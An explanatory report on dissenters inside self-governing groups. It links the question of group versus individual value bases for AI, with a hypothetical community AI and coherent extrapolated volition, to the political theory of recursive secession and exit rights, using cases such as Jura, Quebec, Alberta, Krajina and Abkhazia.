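# Dissenters Inside Self-Governing Communities: Repeated Secession, Rights of Exit and Separate AI Value Bases

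## What are trapped minorities, exit rights and separate value bases?

A trapped minority consists of people inside a seceding or self-governing group who did not want its separation or do not share its values. Political philosophers discuss such people in debates about secession, where a region leaves a state and takes unwilling residents with it, and about multiculturalism, where a religious or cultural minority gains authority over its own affairs and may use it on its own members. In the multicultural case, the usual safeguard for dissenters is a right of exit, meaning a right to leave the group. The same problem arises in deciding whose values a very powerful AI should serve. If each community has its own AI, most communities will include someone whom that AI does not suit.

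Suppose that a religious community of four thousand people has such an AI. The members farm, worship and raise their children together, hold most property in common, and end formal schooling at fourteen because they believe that advanced study breeds pride. The AI plans the farm work, lends from the common fund, teaches in the school and answers questions, all in keeping with the members' values. One member, a woman of nineteen, mostly keeps the faith, but unlike the others she thinks the rule on schooling is a mistake, and she wants to study medicine. The AI refuses to lend her money for college or teach her chemistry, and it is working properly by its designers' standard. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she would have no money and no school certificate, and her family might not speak to her again.

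The value base of an AI system is the set of people whose values its designers built it to serve. The AI in this case has a group base, which consists of the members of one community, with their values combined into a single target. If the AI served only the nineteen-year-old, it would have an individual base, which consists of one person.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Serving people's values could mean doing what they ask, or doing what they would ask if they were better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the difference with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, because in an ordinary sense he wanted box B. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want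 if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

Supplying missing facts is the simplest of the three improvements. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on a reference site about AI, gives an example of each of the other two. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. A campaigner against green shoes who is convinced his motives are good might stop if he could see how much of the campaign was bitterness towards the people who wear them. Yudkowsky's own formula is looser and more demanding, covering what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster", had come closer to being the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The last phrase matters for communities because it means that the AI models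 people as they would influence one another over time. If the AI's value base were only the four thousand, it would presumably model the nineteen-year-old as growing up among the same neighbours.

People have long used claims about what others would want if they were wiser as an excuse to control them, and Yudkowsky knew this. He measured the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today, and he thought humans should keep to short distances with each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his answer. An elder who tells the nineteen-year-old that a wiser version of herself would accept the rule on schooling is making the sort of claim Yudkowsky would not trust from a politician. He allowed a sufficiently capable AI to extrapolate further because he thought different precautions apply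 to it.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI extrapolates the volitions of all humanity and acts where they agree. The Arbital article counts everyone now alive, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. It excludes animals and the dead because the living can extend concern to them if, on reflection, they want to. Part of the appeal of "everyone alive" is that rivals might agree on it in advance instead of fighting over the AI. A reader commenting below the article doubts that this is such a natural choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might want to count everyone who has ever lived. Extrapolation cannot settle the choice of value base, because someone has to make it before any extrapolation begins.

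Where wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Blocking an outcome should also take less agreement than bringing one about, and the narrower the future that people want the AI to steer towards, the more of them must want it. Later in the same essay he dropped these rules from the starting design, because he feared that built-in compromise would make it too hard to improve, and kept them only as guesses about what a pleasant world would contain. They are therefore better read as a statement of intent than as a specification. Where people don't agree, the AI mostly doesn't intervene. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that would turn them into paperclips, so the AI should provide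 it, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. If people's wishes did not cohere on anything, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

All this describes a goal, and Yudkowsky said outright that the essay does not explain how to build anything that pursues it. Arbital advises against trying to give this goal to the first very advanced AI.

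### Why divide humanity into several value bases?

One motive is fear of the majority. Yudkowsky considered a case in which humanity splits into two coherent blocs, of 80% and 20%, and conceded that the larger might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to rule it out by design, because a programmer who writes in the correct answer has taken the decision away from humanity. Arbital describes a similar case in which 90% of people would, even on reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them, and would want this strongly enough to outweigh a passionate minority. It suggests extrapolating the contributors to the AI project separately and giving them a single yes-or-no vote on the result. That might reassure the sponsors, but it would not help four thousand farmers who contributed nothing to the project.

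A second motive follows from the rules about agreement. An AI that serves all of humanity would protect a religious community from catastrophe and otherwise most likely leave it alone. It would not run the school on the community's principles, because steering towards something so particular requires wide agreement, and eight billion people do not agree on those principles. The community's four thousand members may agree enough. A community that wants active help with its way of life therefore has a reason to want its own base.

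The shortest version of the case for separation is in an exchange Yudkowsky published with a reader, Christian Rovner, who disliked the thought of the AI coercing anyone. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he did not share it. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky replied that this already amounts to choosing a design built on individuals. His reply points to an ambiguity in Rovner's answer, since "themselves" can mean the minority as a body or each person in it. If it means the minority as a body, the AI withholds the chemistry lessons from the nineteen-year-old, but if it means each person, the AI teaches her.

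Yudkowsky thought individual value bases might be a fine eventual outcome but were a bad starting point. A collective process can decide to split into individual ones, but separate individual processes would have no shared way to revise the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also worried that infants' volitions, extrapolated entirely on their own, might not include growing into human adults. The objection about permanent mistakes seems to apply to group bases too, since somebody would have to set the terms between communities, including the terms on which a person may move from one to another.

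Proposals for group bases give each community its own value base but divide no further, and the usual reply is that members must then be free to leave. That reply raises a difficulty, the reduction claim that a group base with guaranteed exit is no more than a collection of individual bases. If this is true, the community has authority over the nineteen-year-old only as long as she tolerates it.

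### Leaving as a group and leaving alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* describes the classic form of secession, in which a group living in part of a state's territory tries to create a new state there, leaving the old state smaller. In an exit, one person gives up her membership and leaves, while the community keeps its land, its rules and, in the imagined case, its AI. Leaving on the bus is exit, but if the nineteen-year-old and three hundred sympathisers demanded the eastern half of the valley and an AI of their own, that would be much closer to secession. The burden of moving also falls on different people. After a secession, those who object to it must live under the new authority or move away, whereas in an exit only the objector moves.

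Philosophers disagree about when a group may secede without the consent of the state it is leaving. Under the remedial theory, it may do so only as a last resort against serious injustice. Under the plebiscitary theory, a territorial majority may secede by vote even if it has not suffered injustice, as long as workable states result on both sides of the new border. Under either theory, the seceding territory can include people who did not want to secede.

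The phrase "trapped minorities" enters this discussion through the political theorist Aleksandar Pavković. His *Recursive secession of trapped minorities* (Pavković, 2011) compares the Serbs of the Krajina region, who tried to break away from Croatia while it was leaving Yugoslavia, with Abkhazia, which tried to break away from Georgia, which had emerged from the Soviet Union. Pavković calls these attempts recursive secessions because each was an attempt to secede from a state or group that had itself just seceded. The paper found that the leaders in Krajina and Abkhazia followed remarkably similar political strategies but that the use of military force differed, perhaps because the Krajina leadership depended more heavily on Serbia for arms and supplies. Pavković had already applied the idea to Yugoslavia in a Serbian-language article, *Jugoslovenske rekurzivne secesije u svetlu savremenih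 teorija secesija* (Pavkovic, 2005). *Creating new states*, by Pavković and Radan, treats recursive secession as a type alongside peaceful, violent and sequential secession.

Rabinowitz (2001), in *The Palestinian citizens of Israel, the concept of trapped minority*, used the phrase differently, in an anthropological discussion of minorities that stretch across state borders. This report uses it more broadly than Pavković in one respect. His minorities had territory, leaders and fighters, and could attempt their own secession. The nineteen-year-old has none of these, and she is trapped in the sense that she belongs to a self-governing group that does not share her values.

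Writers on multiculturalism call people in her position "internal minorities" or "minorities within minorities". Eisenberg and Spinner-Halev's collection *Minorities within Minorities* (2005) shifted attention from conflicts between minority and majority, the usual subject, to conflicts inside the minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on multiculturalism lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children among those at risk. It adds that leaders may exaggerate how far their members agree, because a united front strengthens the case for special treatment. An AI designer who asked only the elders what the community values could therefore overestimate that agreement too.

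### Illiberal communities and the right to leave them

In this literature, an illiberal community is one whose internal rules conflict with the freedom and equality that liberal democracies promise their citizens. The term leaves open whether the members are unhappy, whether their beliefs are false, or whether the state should intervene. Illiberal arrangements are common by this definition. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, observed that churches, universities, social clubs and families all regulate belief and conduct in ways that would be plainly unjust if a state did the same to its citizens. For instance, a church may require its clergy to profess a creed, and few people think this wrongs them. But the range is very wide, and Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, includes groups with highly authoritarian structures, groups that reject equality between the sexes, and some that physically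 abuse members, including children.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections from internal restrictions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an external protection is a right that a minority holds against outsiders, to make itself less vulnerable to their economic and political power. An internal restriction is a right that it claims against its own members. Kymlicka defends external protections and rejects internal restrictions. The imagined AI would supply both, since it would protect the community from outsiders by keeping a developer from buying up the farmland and restrict its members by refusing the chemistry lessons. Feminist critics of Kymlicka have argued that the two often occur together in real communities too, because a group that governs itself can decide how to treat its women.

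According to Weinstock, the prevailing view among philosophers in 2005 was that the state should leave such groups alone as long as members have robust rights of exit. On this view, if a member stays despite harsh treatment when no objective obstacle prevents her from leaving, the state should conclude that she values membership more than an end to the treatment. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as an obstacle.

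Formal exit means only that leaving is not forbidden or forcibly prevented, and the nineteen-year-old already has it. Substantive exit means that a person knows of alternatives, is able to leave, and can bear the exit cost. The exit cost is everything she loses by leaving, which may include family, property, standing and faith. The nineteen-year-old may not have substantive exit. To judge, someone would have to find out, for example, whether she knows what a medical school would ask of her, whether she could support herself for a year, and whether her mother would write back. Chandran Kukathas is the best-known defender of the view that formal exit is enough, and Susan Moller Okin is the best-known opponent of that view.

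A related dispute about what counts as an opportunity shows why the line is hard to draw. Brian Barry held that religion and culture may affect a person's willingness to take an opportunity but not whether she has it. David Miller answered that having an opportunity also means being able to take it without excessive hardship. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Miller's point helps minorities when the general law burdens their religious practice. The same point helps the nineteen-year-old against her own community, which will find it awkward to reject if it relies on that point when dealing with the state.

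The rest of the subject concerns two questions. The first is where splitting stops. If four thousand people may have their own value base because they differ from the rest of humanity, it is not obvious why three hundred of them who differ from the others, or even one person, may not. The second is what a right to leave secures, both for people who leave and for those who consider leaving but stay.

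## Why does each secession leave new dissenters with the same claim?

Each secession can leave new dissenters who have the same argument for leaving. Suppose a region votes to leave its state on the grounds that nobody should have to live under a government they would rather not belong to. If the people who voted to stay are a majority in one of the region's districts, they can use the same argument to leave the region. That district will also contain people who wanted to leave the state with the region, and if they are a majority in one of its villages, they can use the argument to leave the district.

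The argument works only if a majority's wish to leave is a sufficient reason for secession and the area in which people first counted the votes has no special status. Someone who justifies the first secession differently can resist the argument. Under the remedial theory, for instance, a persecuted region may leave, but a district inside it has no claim unless the new state persecutes that district. Supporters of the plebiscitary theory cannot reply in this way, because they do not require a region to have a grievance before it secedes.

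Real secessionists tend to expose themselves to this argument. In *Majoritarianism and Secession*, Mueller finds the same irony in the cases for leaving made in Catalonia, Flanders, Quebec and Scotland. When a state decides by simple majority across the whole country, a cultural minority can lose every vote it cares about, and this is one of its main motives for seceding. It then proposes to decide independence by simple majority across the region, where a new minority can lose in the same way. In Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, the economist Vladimir Gligorov asked why he should be a minority in someone else's state "when you could be a minority in mine", a question repeated in an article from the peace network TRANSCEND.

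### Lincoln's warning

The best-known statement of the argument is much older and comes from Abraham Lincoln's *First Inaugural Address* of 4 March 1861, when seven southern states had already declared that they had left the United States. Lincoln argued mainly that they had no legal power to leave, because the Union was perpetual and one party to a contract cannot dissolve it alone. He then gave a second argument that does not depend on the law.

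Lincoln argued that no constitution can answer every question in advance. The American one did not specify whether Congress could prohibit slavery in the western territories or had to protect it there. People divide into a majority and a minority over such questions, and if neither gives way, government stops. A minority that secedes rather than give way sets a precedent for its own dissenters, since "a minority of their own will secede from them" as soon as the new majority refuses their demands. Lincoln asked why part of the new confederacy might not leave it in a year or two, just as the confederacy was now leaving the Union. He added that people who favoured disunion were already developing the temper to do it.

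This is partly a prediction, and it came true sooner than Lincoln suggested. Delegates from north-western Virginia refused to follow their state out of the Union, and in October 1861 voters there approved a state of their own by 18,408 to 781, on a low turnout and with Union troops in much of the area. Lincoln signed the bill to admit West Virginia at the end of 1862. He answered the complaint that this was also secession by saying that secession against the Constitution differs from secession in favour of it. That is a fair answer for someone who accepts the legal argument, but it depends on that argument, because the precedent alone gives no reason to support one secession over another.

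In the other part of his argument, Lincoln accused secessionists of inconsistency, and here he overreached a little. He concluded that rejecting the majority principle must lead to anarchy or despotism, because unanimity is impossible and permanent minority rule is unacceptable. But a secessionist can fully accept majority rule and dispute only the area whose majority should decide. Lincoln answered that the area should be the whole Union because the Union was perpetual, but that makes the dispute a legal one again.

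The southern states also did not count everyone within the area they had chosen. In South Carolina and Mississippi, enslaved people were more than half of the population, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to leave the Union. They had far more at stake than the white unionists who could vote.

Lincoln allowed one exception. He thought revolution might be morally justified if a majority used its numbers to deprive a minority of a vital right plainly stated in the Constitution, and he denied only that this had happened. His position is close to what later writers call a remedial theory, and it let him condemn Southern secession without condemning every possible secession.

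### Beran's repeated vote

Lincoln had warned of repeated secession, but the political philosopher Harry Beran accepted it as a principle. In a 1984 article and a longer 1998 piece, he argued that liberals should let a region leave if most of its people want to, and should then let parts of that region leave as well.

His argument, as Webb (2006) reconstructs it in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, begins with the premise that individual adults govern themselves. Only a person's own consent can therefore make her a member of an association. Since a state is an association, it has no moral claims on its subjects beyond those they have freely accepted. The only just political divisions are then the ones that reflect people's willingness to live together, and a state needs a special reason to keep a group when most of the group's members want to leave.

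Consent belongs to individuals, but states occupy land, and neighbours cannot easily live under different states. Beran therefore lets what he calls territorial communities decide whether to secede. Mavric, in a thesis on the break-up of Yugoslavia, quotes his definition, which requires a common habitat, numerous families and the ability to continue through time as a distinct entity. The members must also see themselves as a group. If a smaller community and the larger one that contains it disagree about a border, the smaller one always prevails. Pavlović (2022), in *Examining Normative and Applicable Aspects of the Plebiscitary Theory of Secession*, reports a further condition from Beran's 1984 article. A secession is just only if the new state guarantees the right to leave to every group inside it that wants to go.

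The outvoted side can therefore ask for another vote in a smaller area where it is stronger, and the losers of that vote can do the same. Beran claims in the 1998 piece that this procedure "maximizes the number of individuals who live in mutually desired political association" (quoted in Graíño Ferrer and Kühn, *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*).

Suppose 600 of a region's 1,000 voters want to leave their state and 400 want to stay. When the region secedes, the 600 no longer live in a state they want to leave, but the 400 now do. In one district of 250 voters, 200 opposed secession and 50 supported it, so the district votes to rejoin the old state. This gives the 200 the state they prefer and puts the 50 back in the one they wanted to leave. One village in that district has 60 voters, including 40 of the 50 who supported secession and 20 who opposed it. The village votes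 to return to the new state, as the 40 prefer, and the 20 are again in a state they want to leave.

| Who votes | Result | People on the wrong side afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | The region is still in the old state | 600 |
| The region, 1,000 voters | Leaves the old state, 600 to 400 | 400 |
| The district, 250 voters | Rejoins the old state, 200 to 50 | 250 |
| The village, 60 voters | Returns to the new state, 40 to 20 | 230 |

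The final 230 consist of 200 opponents in the rest of the region, 10 supporters in the rest of the district, and 20 opponents in the village. Those 20 lost the regional vote, won the district vote, lost the village vote, and are back in the state they voted against at the start.

Every vote in the table lowers the total by its margin, which was 200 in the region, 150 in the district and 20 in the village. The total cannot rise, because an area changes hands only when more of its voters want the change than oppose it. To that extent Beran is right. If people's wishes stay the same, repeated voting never leaves more of them on the wrong side of a border than a single vote does.

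But the total number of people trapped need not fall very far. After the voting, each area has *a* people who want the new state and *b* who want the old one, and it goes to the larger side. The smaller side is trapped, so the total is the sum of min(*a*, *b*) over all the areas. This sum is zero only if every area is unanimous.

How far repeated secession can reduce the number of trapped opponents depends on where they live. If the 400 opponents were scattered evenly through the region, so that every street divided three to two in favour of leaving, they would have no majority anywhere, and further votes would leave all 400 trapped. The number would begin to fall only when voting areas shrank to roughly the size of a household, and only an area with a single voter is certain to be unanimous. Plebiscitary theorists set limits well before that point, chiefly by requiring that a new state be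 able to function, but these limits end the voting without freeing those who are still trapped.

The opponents who still cannot leave may also be worse off than before. When the new state was formed, the 400 opponents were 40% of its voters, enough to win allies and influence a government. When the district secedes, the 200 opponents best placed to leave take their votes with them, and the other 200 are left among 750 voters, a little over a quarter.

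Some people cannot get what they want even from repeated votes. The Open University short course *Nationalism, self-determination and secession* notes that Beran's method favours secessionists over integrationists. An opponent of secession may want the old state to stay whole, not just to live in it herself. When her district rejoins the old state, that state is still missing most of the region. People elsewhere in the old state may also want it to stay whole, but they had no vote. The course uses Northern Ireland to show that who gets to vote is itself part of the dispute, since a vote on joining the Irish Republic could include only the province, or everyone in the United Kingdom and the Republic.

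### Who decides where to count?

Repeated voting has a more basic problem. As the lawyer Ivor Jennings observed in 1956, the people cannot decide a question of borders until someone decides who the people are. Beran thought that repeating the vote solved this problem because it always yields a definite result. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn agree that it always yields a result, but they side with Jennings. They argue that somebody must first mark out the area that votes, and that making the areas smaller only moves this decision to a lower level.

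The numbers in the example support them. Suppose that whoever drew the district had included a neighbouring valley with 160 voters, all in favour of leaving. The larger district would have had 200 opponents and 210 supporters, so it would have stayed in the new state, and 400 people would have remained trapped instead of 250. Beran can reply that the original 250 could demand their own vote as a smaller community within the larger district. That works if any group may draw its own boundary, but then the people who draw it will already have a good idea of how everyone inside will vote, and will draw it accordingly. The vote then mostly confirms a result that was decided when the boundary was drawn.

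Catalan separatists have increasingly defended independence as a democratic choice and less as something owed to an ancient nation. In response, their opponents invented Tabarnia as a joke. It is a region around Barcelona and Tarragona that would use the same right to leave an independent Catalonia and remain in Spain. According to Graíño Ferrer and Kühn, Tabarnia forces separatists to reveal the basis of their claim. If any group of people with a common will has the right to secede, Tabarnia has it too. Separatists who answer that Catalonia is a real political unit and Tabarnia is not are relying on nationhood after all. The objection works against anyone who relies on choice alone, but not against a separatist who argues openly from nationhood.

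It is also somewhat artificial to treat the people of a district as though they had chosen one another. People usually move for work or a house and become attached to their neighbours later, if at all. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn add that if borders followed the wishes of whoever lived in each small area, moving house would become a political act, and people would lose some of the ease of movement that large modern states allow. They also see a practical danger in the borders that could result. Beran expected that his rule, applied to Yugoslavia, would have made many Serbian communities in Croatia and Bosnia part of Serbia, and some Croatian ones part of Croatia. He accepted that some states might contain independent microstates and pockets of a neighbour's territory. A government would probably need a great many treaties to run a railway or a water supply across such a map.

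Pavlović raises a different objection, that the conclusion does not follow from the premise about individuals. A voter on the losing side has taken part in the decision, but the majority has determined her political membership for her. In the example this is true of 400 people after one vote and still of 230 after three. If self-determination is a right of individuals, Beran's procedure violates it less often than a single vote would. If it is a right of communities, Beran must explain which communities have it, and the appeal to individual freedom does not explain that.

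Webb doubts the premise that consent is the only source of obligation, because parents have duties to their children, and doctors to their patients, that they cannot cancel by withdrawing consent. He also asks what happens to people trapped by a secession when the new state is less liberal than the old one. If liberals allow only liberal groups to secede, few movements will qualify, and the aim of putting as many people as possible in states of their choice will fail. If they also allow illiberal groups to secede, dissenters will lose more than a vote. Webb names women, people who abandon the group's religion, and homosexuals as those who may suffer. The count in the table does not distinguish these people from dissenters with minor objections, such as disliking the new flag.

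### Repeated votes in Jura

Switzerland has come closest to carrying out Beran's procedure, and started doing so before he published it. The Jura was a largely French-speaking and partly Catholic area of the mainly German-speaking, Protestant canton of Bern. On 23 June 1974, its seven districts voted on whether to form their own canton, and the proposal passed by 36,802 to 34,057.

The overall result was narrow, but the districts were sharply divided. The three northern districts voted in favour by 24,246 to 8,572. The three southern ones, also French-speaking but mostly Protestant, voted against by 21,366 to 11,123, as did German-speaking Laufen by 4,119 to 1,433. Under rules that Bern had added to its constitution in 1970, districts on the losing side could ask for a second vote, and communes along the resulting border could then ask for a third. In March 1975 the southern districts voted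 to stay with Bern. That September eight communes on the edge of the south chose to join the north, while the town of Moutier narrowly chose Bern. The new canton of Jura began in 1979 with only part of the territory whose combined vote had approved it.

The 1974 figures allow a rough test of Beran's claim. A single binding vote would have put all 34,057 opponents into the new canton. If each district had instead followed its own majority, the losing sides would have been 8,572 voters in the north, 11,123 in the south and 1,433 in Laufen, a total of 21,128. Assuming views stayed the same, voting by district would have left nearly 13,000 fewer people in a canton they did not want, but almost a third of voters would still have been in that position.

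The dispute in Moutier continued for decades. In June 2017 the town voted by 2,067 to 1,930 to join Jura, but the authorities annulled the result because of irregularities. A repeat vote in March 2021 passed more clearly, by 2,114 to 1,740, and the town changed cantons on 1 January 2026, more than fifty years after the first vote on separating Jura from Bern. Neighbouring Belprahon had voted by a handful of votes to stay with Bern. The 1,740 people who lost in Moutier could in principle look for a part of the town where they are the majority, though nobody seems to have thought this worth doing.

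The Jura dispute involved some violence, including arson by militants in the 1960s and riots in Moutier in 1975. It was also not a full secession, because everyone involved remained a Swiss citizen under the same army, currency and federal courts. People left in a canton they did not want to belong to had some cause for complaint, but they kept their federal rights.

### Indigenous peoples in Quebec and Alberta

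In Canada, the dissenters made their claim before the larger vote took place. Quebec held a referendum on sovereignty on 30 October 1995. In the week before it, the Cree of James Bay and the Inuit of Nunavik, in the north of the province, held their own votes. About 96% of the Cree who voted opposed Quebec taking them and their territory out of Canada, and the Inuit rejected sovereignty by a similar margin. Quebec as a whole then voted No by 50.6% to 49.4%, a difference of about 54,000 votes. Sovereigntist leaders had argued that Quebec would keep all its territory if it left, and the narrow No meant nobody had to decide whether they were right.

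The Cree and Inuit could have rested their case on the recursion argument, since they were a large majority across an enormous area. They also had claims that did not depend on being a majority. Their peoples had lived there long before Quebec or Canada existed, Canada had attached most of the land to Quebec only in 1898 and 1912, and a 1975 agreement gave them rights against both governments. Of these arguments, a Montreal district with a federalist majority could use only the recursion argument.

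In *Secession, Law, and Rights*, Kofman (2000) defends a right of national groups to secede but argues against repeating the process, denying that minorities within the new state should normally have the same right. He sees the right as a way to give a national identity a state in which it can develop, which does not require every member of the nation to live there. English-speakers in Quebec and Russians in the Baltic republics can look to a state elsewhere, so he thinks minority rights and easy contact with that state should be enough for them. He makes an exception for minorities that are very concentrated or can show that the new state is likely to violate their rights. His general argument has some force for English-speakers in Montreal but much less for the Cree, who have no other state to look to.

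The same issue arose in Alberta, which voted on 19 October 2026 on whether to begin a process that might lead to a later vote on independence. First Nations leaders had objected that a provincial majority could not take their lands out of Canada. Their ancestors made Treaties 6, 7 and 8, which cover almost all of the province, with the Crown in 1876, 1877 and 1899, before Alberta became a province in 1905. On this view, Albertans were proposing to vote on an arrangement that the province had never been party to. The objection is to holding the vote over that territory, whatever the result.

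As in Quebec, the separatists lost, so the question was never put to the test. According to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), unofficial results with more than 1.5 million votes counted showed 76% for remaining in Canada and close to 24% for starting the process. Keith Wilson, a separatist leader, took comfort in the thought that at least a quarter of Albertans wanted better treatment for the province. Separatists are now the outvoted minority within Alberta. If some rural area had a separatist majority, Beran's principle would let it secede alone, provided it could function as a state. But the separatists campaigned for all of Alberta to leave, and a movement that wants the whole province has little reason to accept a small part of it.

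### Krajina and Abkhazia

On 12 May 1991, voters in Krajina, the Serb-majority region of Croatia, chose almost unanimously to stay in Yugoslavia with Serbia. On 19 May, about 93% of those who voted in Croatia as a whole chose independence, though most Serbs did not vote. Both sides could report an overwhelming result because Croatia's leaders counted votes across the republic, while Krajina's leaders counted only those in their region.

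An arbitration commission set up by European governments settled the legal question in favour of the republics, whose internal borders became international ones. Mavric compares this to giving blankets of the same size to freezing people of very different sizes. The arrangement suited Slovenia, which was fairly homogeneous, but Croatia contained a concentrated minority that had already said it did not want to leave Yugoslavia. Mavric also points out that Yugoslavia's communist government had drawn the borders to hold its republics together, not to separate states.

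Drawing on Pavković's 2000 article, Mavric applies the theories of secession to the case. Slovenia's secession was justified under Beran's conditions because no group inside it was asking to leave, but Croatia's was not, because Croatia refused its Serbs the right it had used itself. The Krajina leaders' secession also failed to meet the conditions, because the Croats living in Krajina were not free to vote on their own future. Mavric concludes that Beran's theory is the best starting point for thinking about recursive secession. That is plausible as a judgement about consistency, but nearly every party violated the principle, so it offers little guidance about what they would have done if someone had announced it in advance.

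Abkhazia fits the theory less well. In the 1989 Soviet census, the Abkhaz were only about 18% of the region's population and Georgians about 46%, so the Abkhaz could not have won a vote by themselves. In March 1991, nearly everyone who voted there chose to preserve the Soviet Union, with Russians and Armenians joining the Abkhaz, but most Georgians boycotted the poll and turnout was only a little over half. Two weeks later, Georgia voted almost unanimously for independence.

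Both disputes ended in war, which the dissenters won in Abkhazia and lost in Krajina. In 1993 Abkhaz forces, helped by Russia and by fighters from the North Caucasus, drove out the Georgian army, and most of the region's Georgians fled or were expelled. In August 1995 Croatia retook Krajina by force, and most of its Serbs fled. Pavković suggested Krajina's dependence on Serbia as a reason for the different use of force. The end of the war fits that explanation, since Serbia did not send its army to save the Krajina leaders.

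### Why some cases stayed peaceful

Kofman argues that wars are caused by attempts to crush secessions, not by the secessions themselves. He lists several secessions that happened without war, including Norway's from Sweden in 1905, Iceland's from Denmark in 1944 and Slovakia's from Czechoslovakia in 1993. He concedes that wars would also be avoided if secessionists gave up their demands, but he thinks it is easier to make a government let a region go than to make people accept rule they regard as foreign.

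His list is evidence against the view that secession must lead to bloodshed, but it is little help in understanding repeated secession, because Norway and Iceland had no large region that wanted to remain with the old state. Where such a region exists, his account of who is to blame is harder to apply, because the same government can be both a secessionist and a defender of territorial unity, as Croatia was in its disputes with Yugoslavia and then Krajina.

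Jura is better compared with the two wars, since in all three places some people within the departing area wanted something else. Bern had set the order of the votes four years before the first one, so the southern districts knew in June 1974 that they would have another chance. Croatia and Georgia offered no further vote to Serbs and Abkhaz who disliked the result. The stakes were also lower in Jura, where southerners who lost would have had a new cantonal government. Many Serbs in Croatia remembered the murder of Serbs under the Croatian fascist state of the 1940s and feared for their lives, and politicians and broadcasters in Belgrade encouraged that fear. Outsiders also supplied weapons in Krajina and Abkhazia.

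There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most. Jura does not establish that an agreed series of votes would have prevented the war in Croatia, where armed men had closed roads months before either referendum. Quebec and Alberta do not help answer the question, because the larger secession failed and the dissenters inside it never had to act.

### Moving people instead of borders

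The other way to put people in the state they want is to move them. Lister (2015), in *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers*, uses "population transfer" for any case in which a secession, or a similar process, causes a significant group to leave because they do not want to be in the state they end up in. Someone who crosses the new border for a better job does not count. The definition includes people who leave without being forced, as well as forced movements such as the compulsory exchange between Greece and Turkey in 1923 and the expulsion of Georgians from Abkhazia.

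Lister thinks theorists of secession have neglected population transfers partly because no serious theorist recommends expulsion. They assume that transfers happen only in unjust secessions, or that refugee law will deal with them. Lister replies that people will leave after a just secession too. A government could stop them only by forcing them to stay, as the Soviet Union and East Germany did, and that would be a further injustice. Those who leave will often not be refugees, because nobody has persecuted them. But they object to living under an authority they did not choose, and plebiscitary theorists accept a very similar complaint from secessionists. If that complaint can justify a new border, the new state can hardly claim that it owes nothing to people who give up their homes because of it.

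Mavric reports David Miller's suggestion that, where a new state cannot be trusted with its minorities, governments might pay people to move, under international supervision and without coercion. Mavric doubts that many would accept. Lister's examples give another reason for caution, since governments have agreed to population exchanges that were much less voluntary for the people who had to move.

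Population transfer also changes how Beran's votes would work in practice. A district can become unanimous because its borders follow the wishes of its people or because those who disagree have gone, and either way nobody is counted as trapped. A leader with the support of 55% of a town has a reason to want some of the other 45% to leave before the next vote. Kofman warns that if every territorial majority had a right to secede, any neighbourhood could claim statehood, and the worst result would be armed conflict and ethnic cleansing. The danger is greatest where the two sides live mixed together, which is also where repeated voting frees the fewest people.

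Where everyone waits peacefully for the result, repeated voting instead reduces the number of people who have a reason to move. In the example of the 1,000 voters, that number fell from 400 after the first vote to 230 after the third, so the new borders would have spared 170 people the move. This is an advantage of Beran's approach, but it depends on people trusting that the later votes will take place. A family in the district that expects to be stuck in the new state may sell its house and leave after the first vote, and it will then not vote in the second.

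## What can stop the splitting before it reaches single persons?

Beran's repeated votes could continue until the splitting reaches single voters, so anyone who accepts a first secession because its supporters chose it needs a reason to refuse a later one. The reason is principled if the smaller group lacks whatever gave the larger group its claim. It is practical if the two claims are alike but honouring the later one would be too burdensome. The difference matters to the people refused, because a practical reason may no longer hold if the burden falls.

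### Two states that can function

Plebiscitary theorists require workable states on both sides of a new border. For Christopher Wellman, the most prominent of them, a workable state is one that can protect basic rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this condition comes from his account of why states may coerce people, which holds that a state may rule a territory only as far as is necessary to protect people's rights. If a region can protect its own people and the rest of the country can manage without it, the residents' wish to leave overrides the state's claim to the region. Wellman compares this to parents' authority, which shrinks as a child learns to look after herself.

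The condition is therefore principled, and Wellman also expects it to limit the splitting, because small populations with few resources will usually fail it. He and Andrew Altman wrote that it would prevent "hyper-balkanization", in which pockets of sovereignty form inside a state. In *Secession and Political Capacity*, Angell and Huseby (2023) reply that a state's capacity depends on its resources, not its size. Monaco covers less than two square kilometres, and nobody doubts that it can educate its residents and treat their illnesses. Angell and Huseby also imagine Amazonia, a warehouse that Jeff Bezos turns into a state for about a hundred friends and relatives, who are taught by tutors flown in from abroad and flown out for medical treatment. Aran, a Pyrenean community of some 10,000 people who have their own language and oppose Catalan independence, could not afford that, but it might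 share hospitals and colleges with other small states. Depending on outsiders would not disqualify such places, since no existing state makes all its own medicines.

Altman and Wellman cannot appeal to defence to stop the splitting, although it looks like a better obstacle because a warehouse cannot repel an army. They hold that a people keeps its right to self-determination when a stronger power conquers or colonises it. Angell and Huseby add that if other people's wrongdoing could cancel the right, a government could block any secession by threatening to poison its own citizens' water, because the split would then no longer leave two working states.

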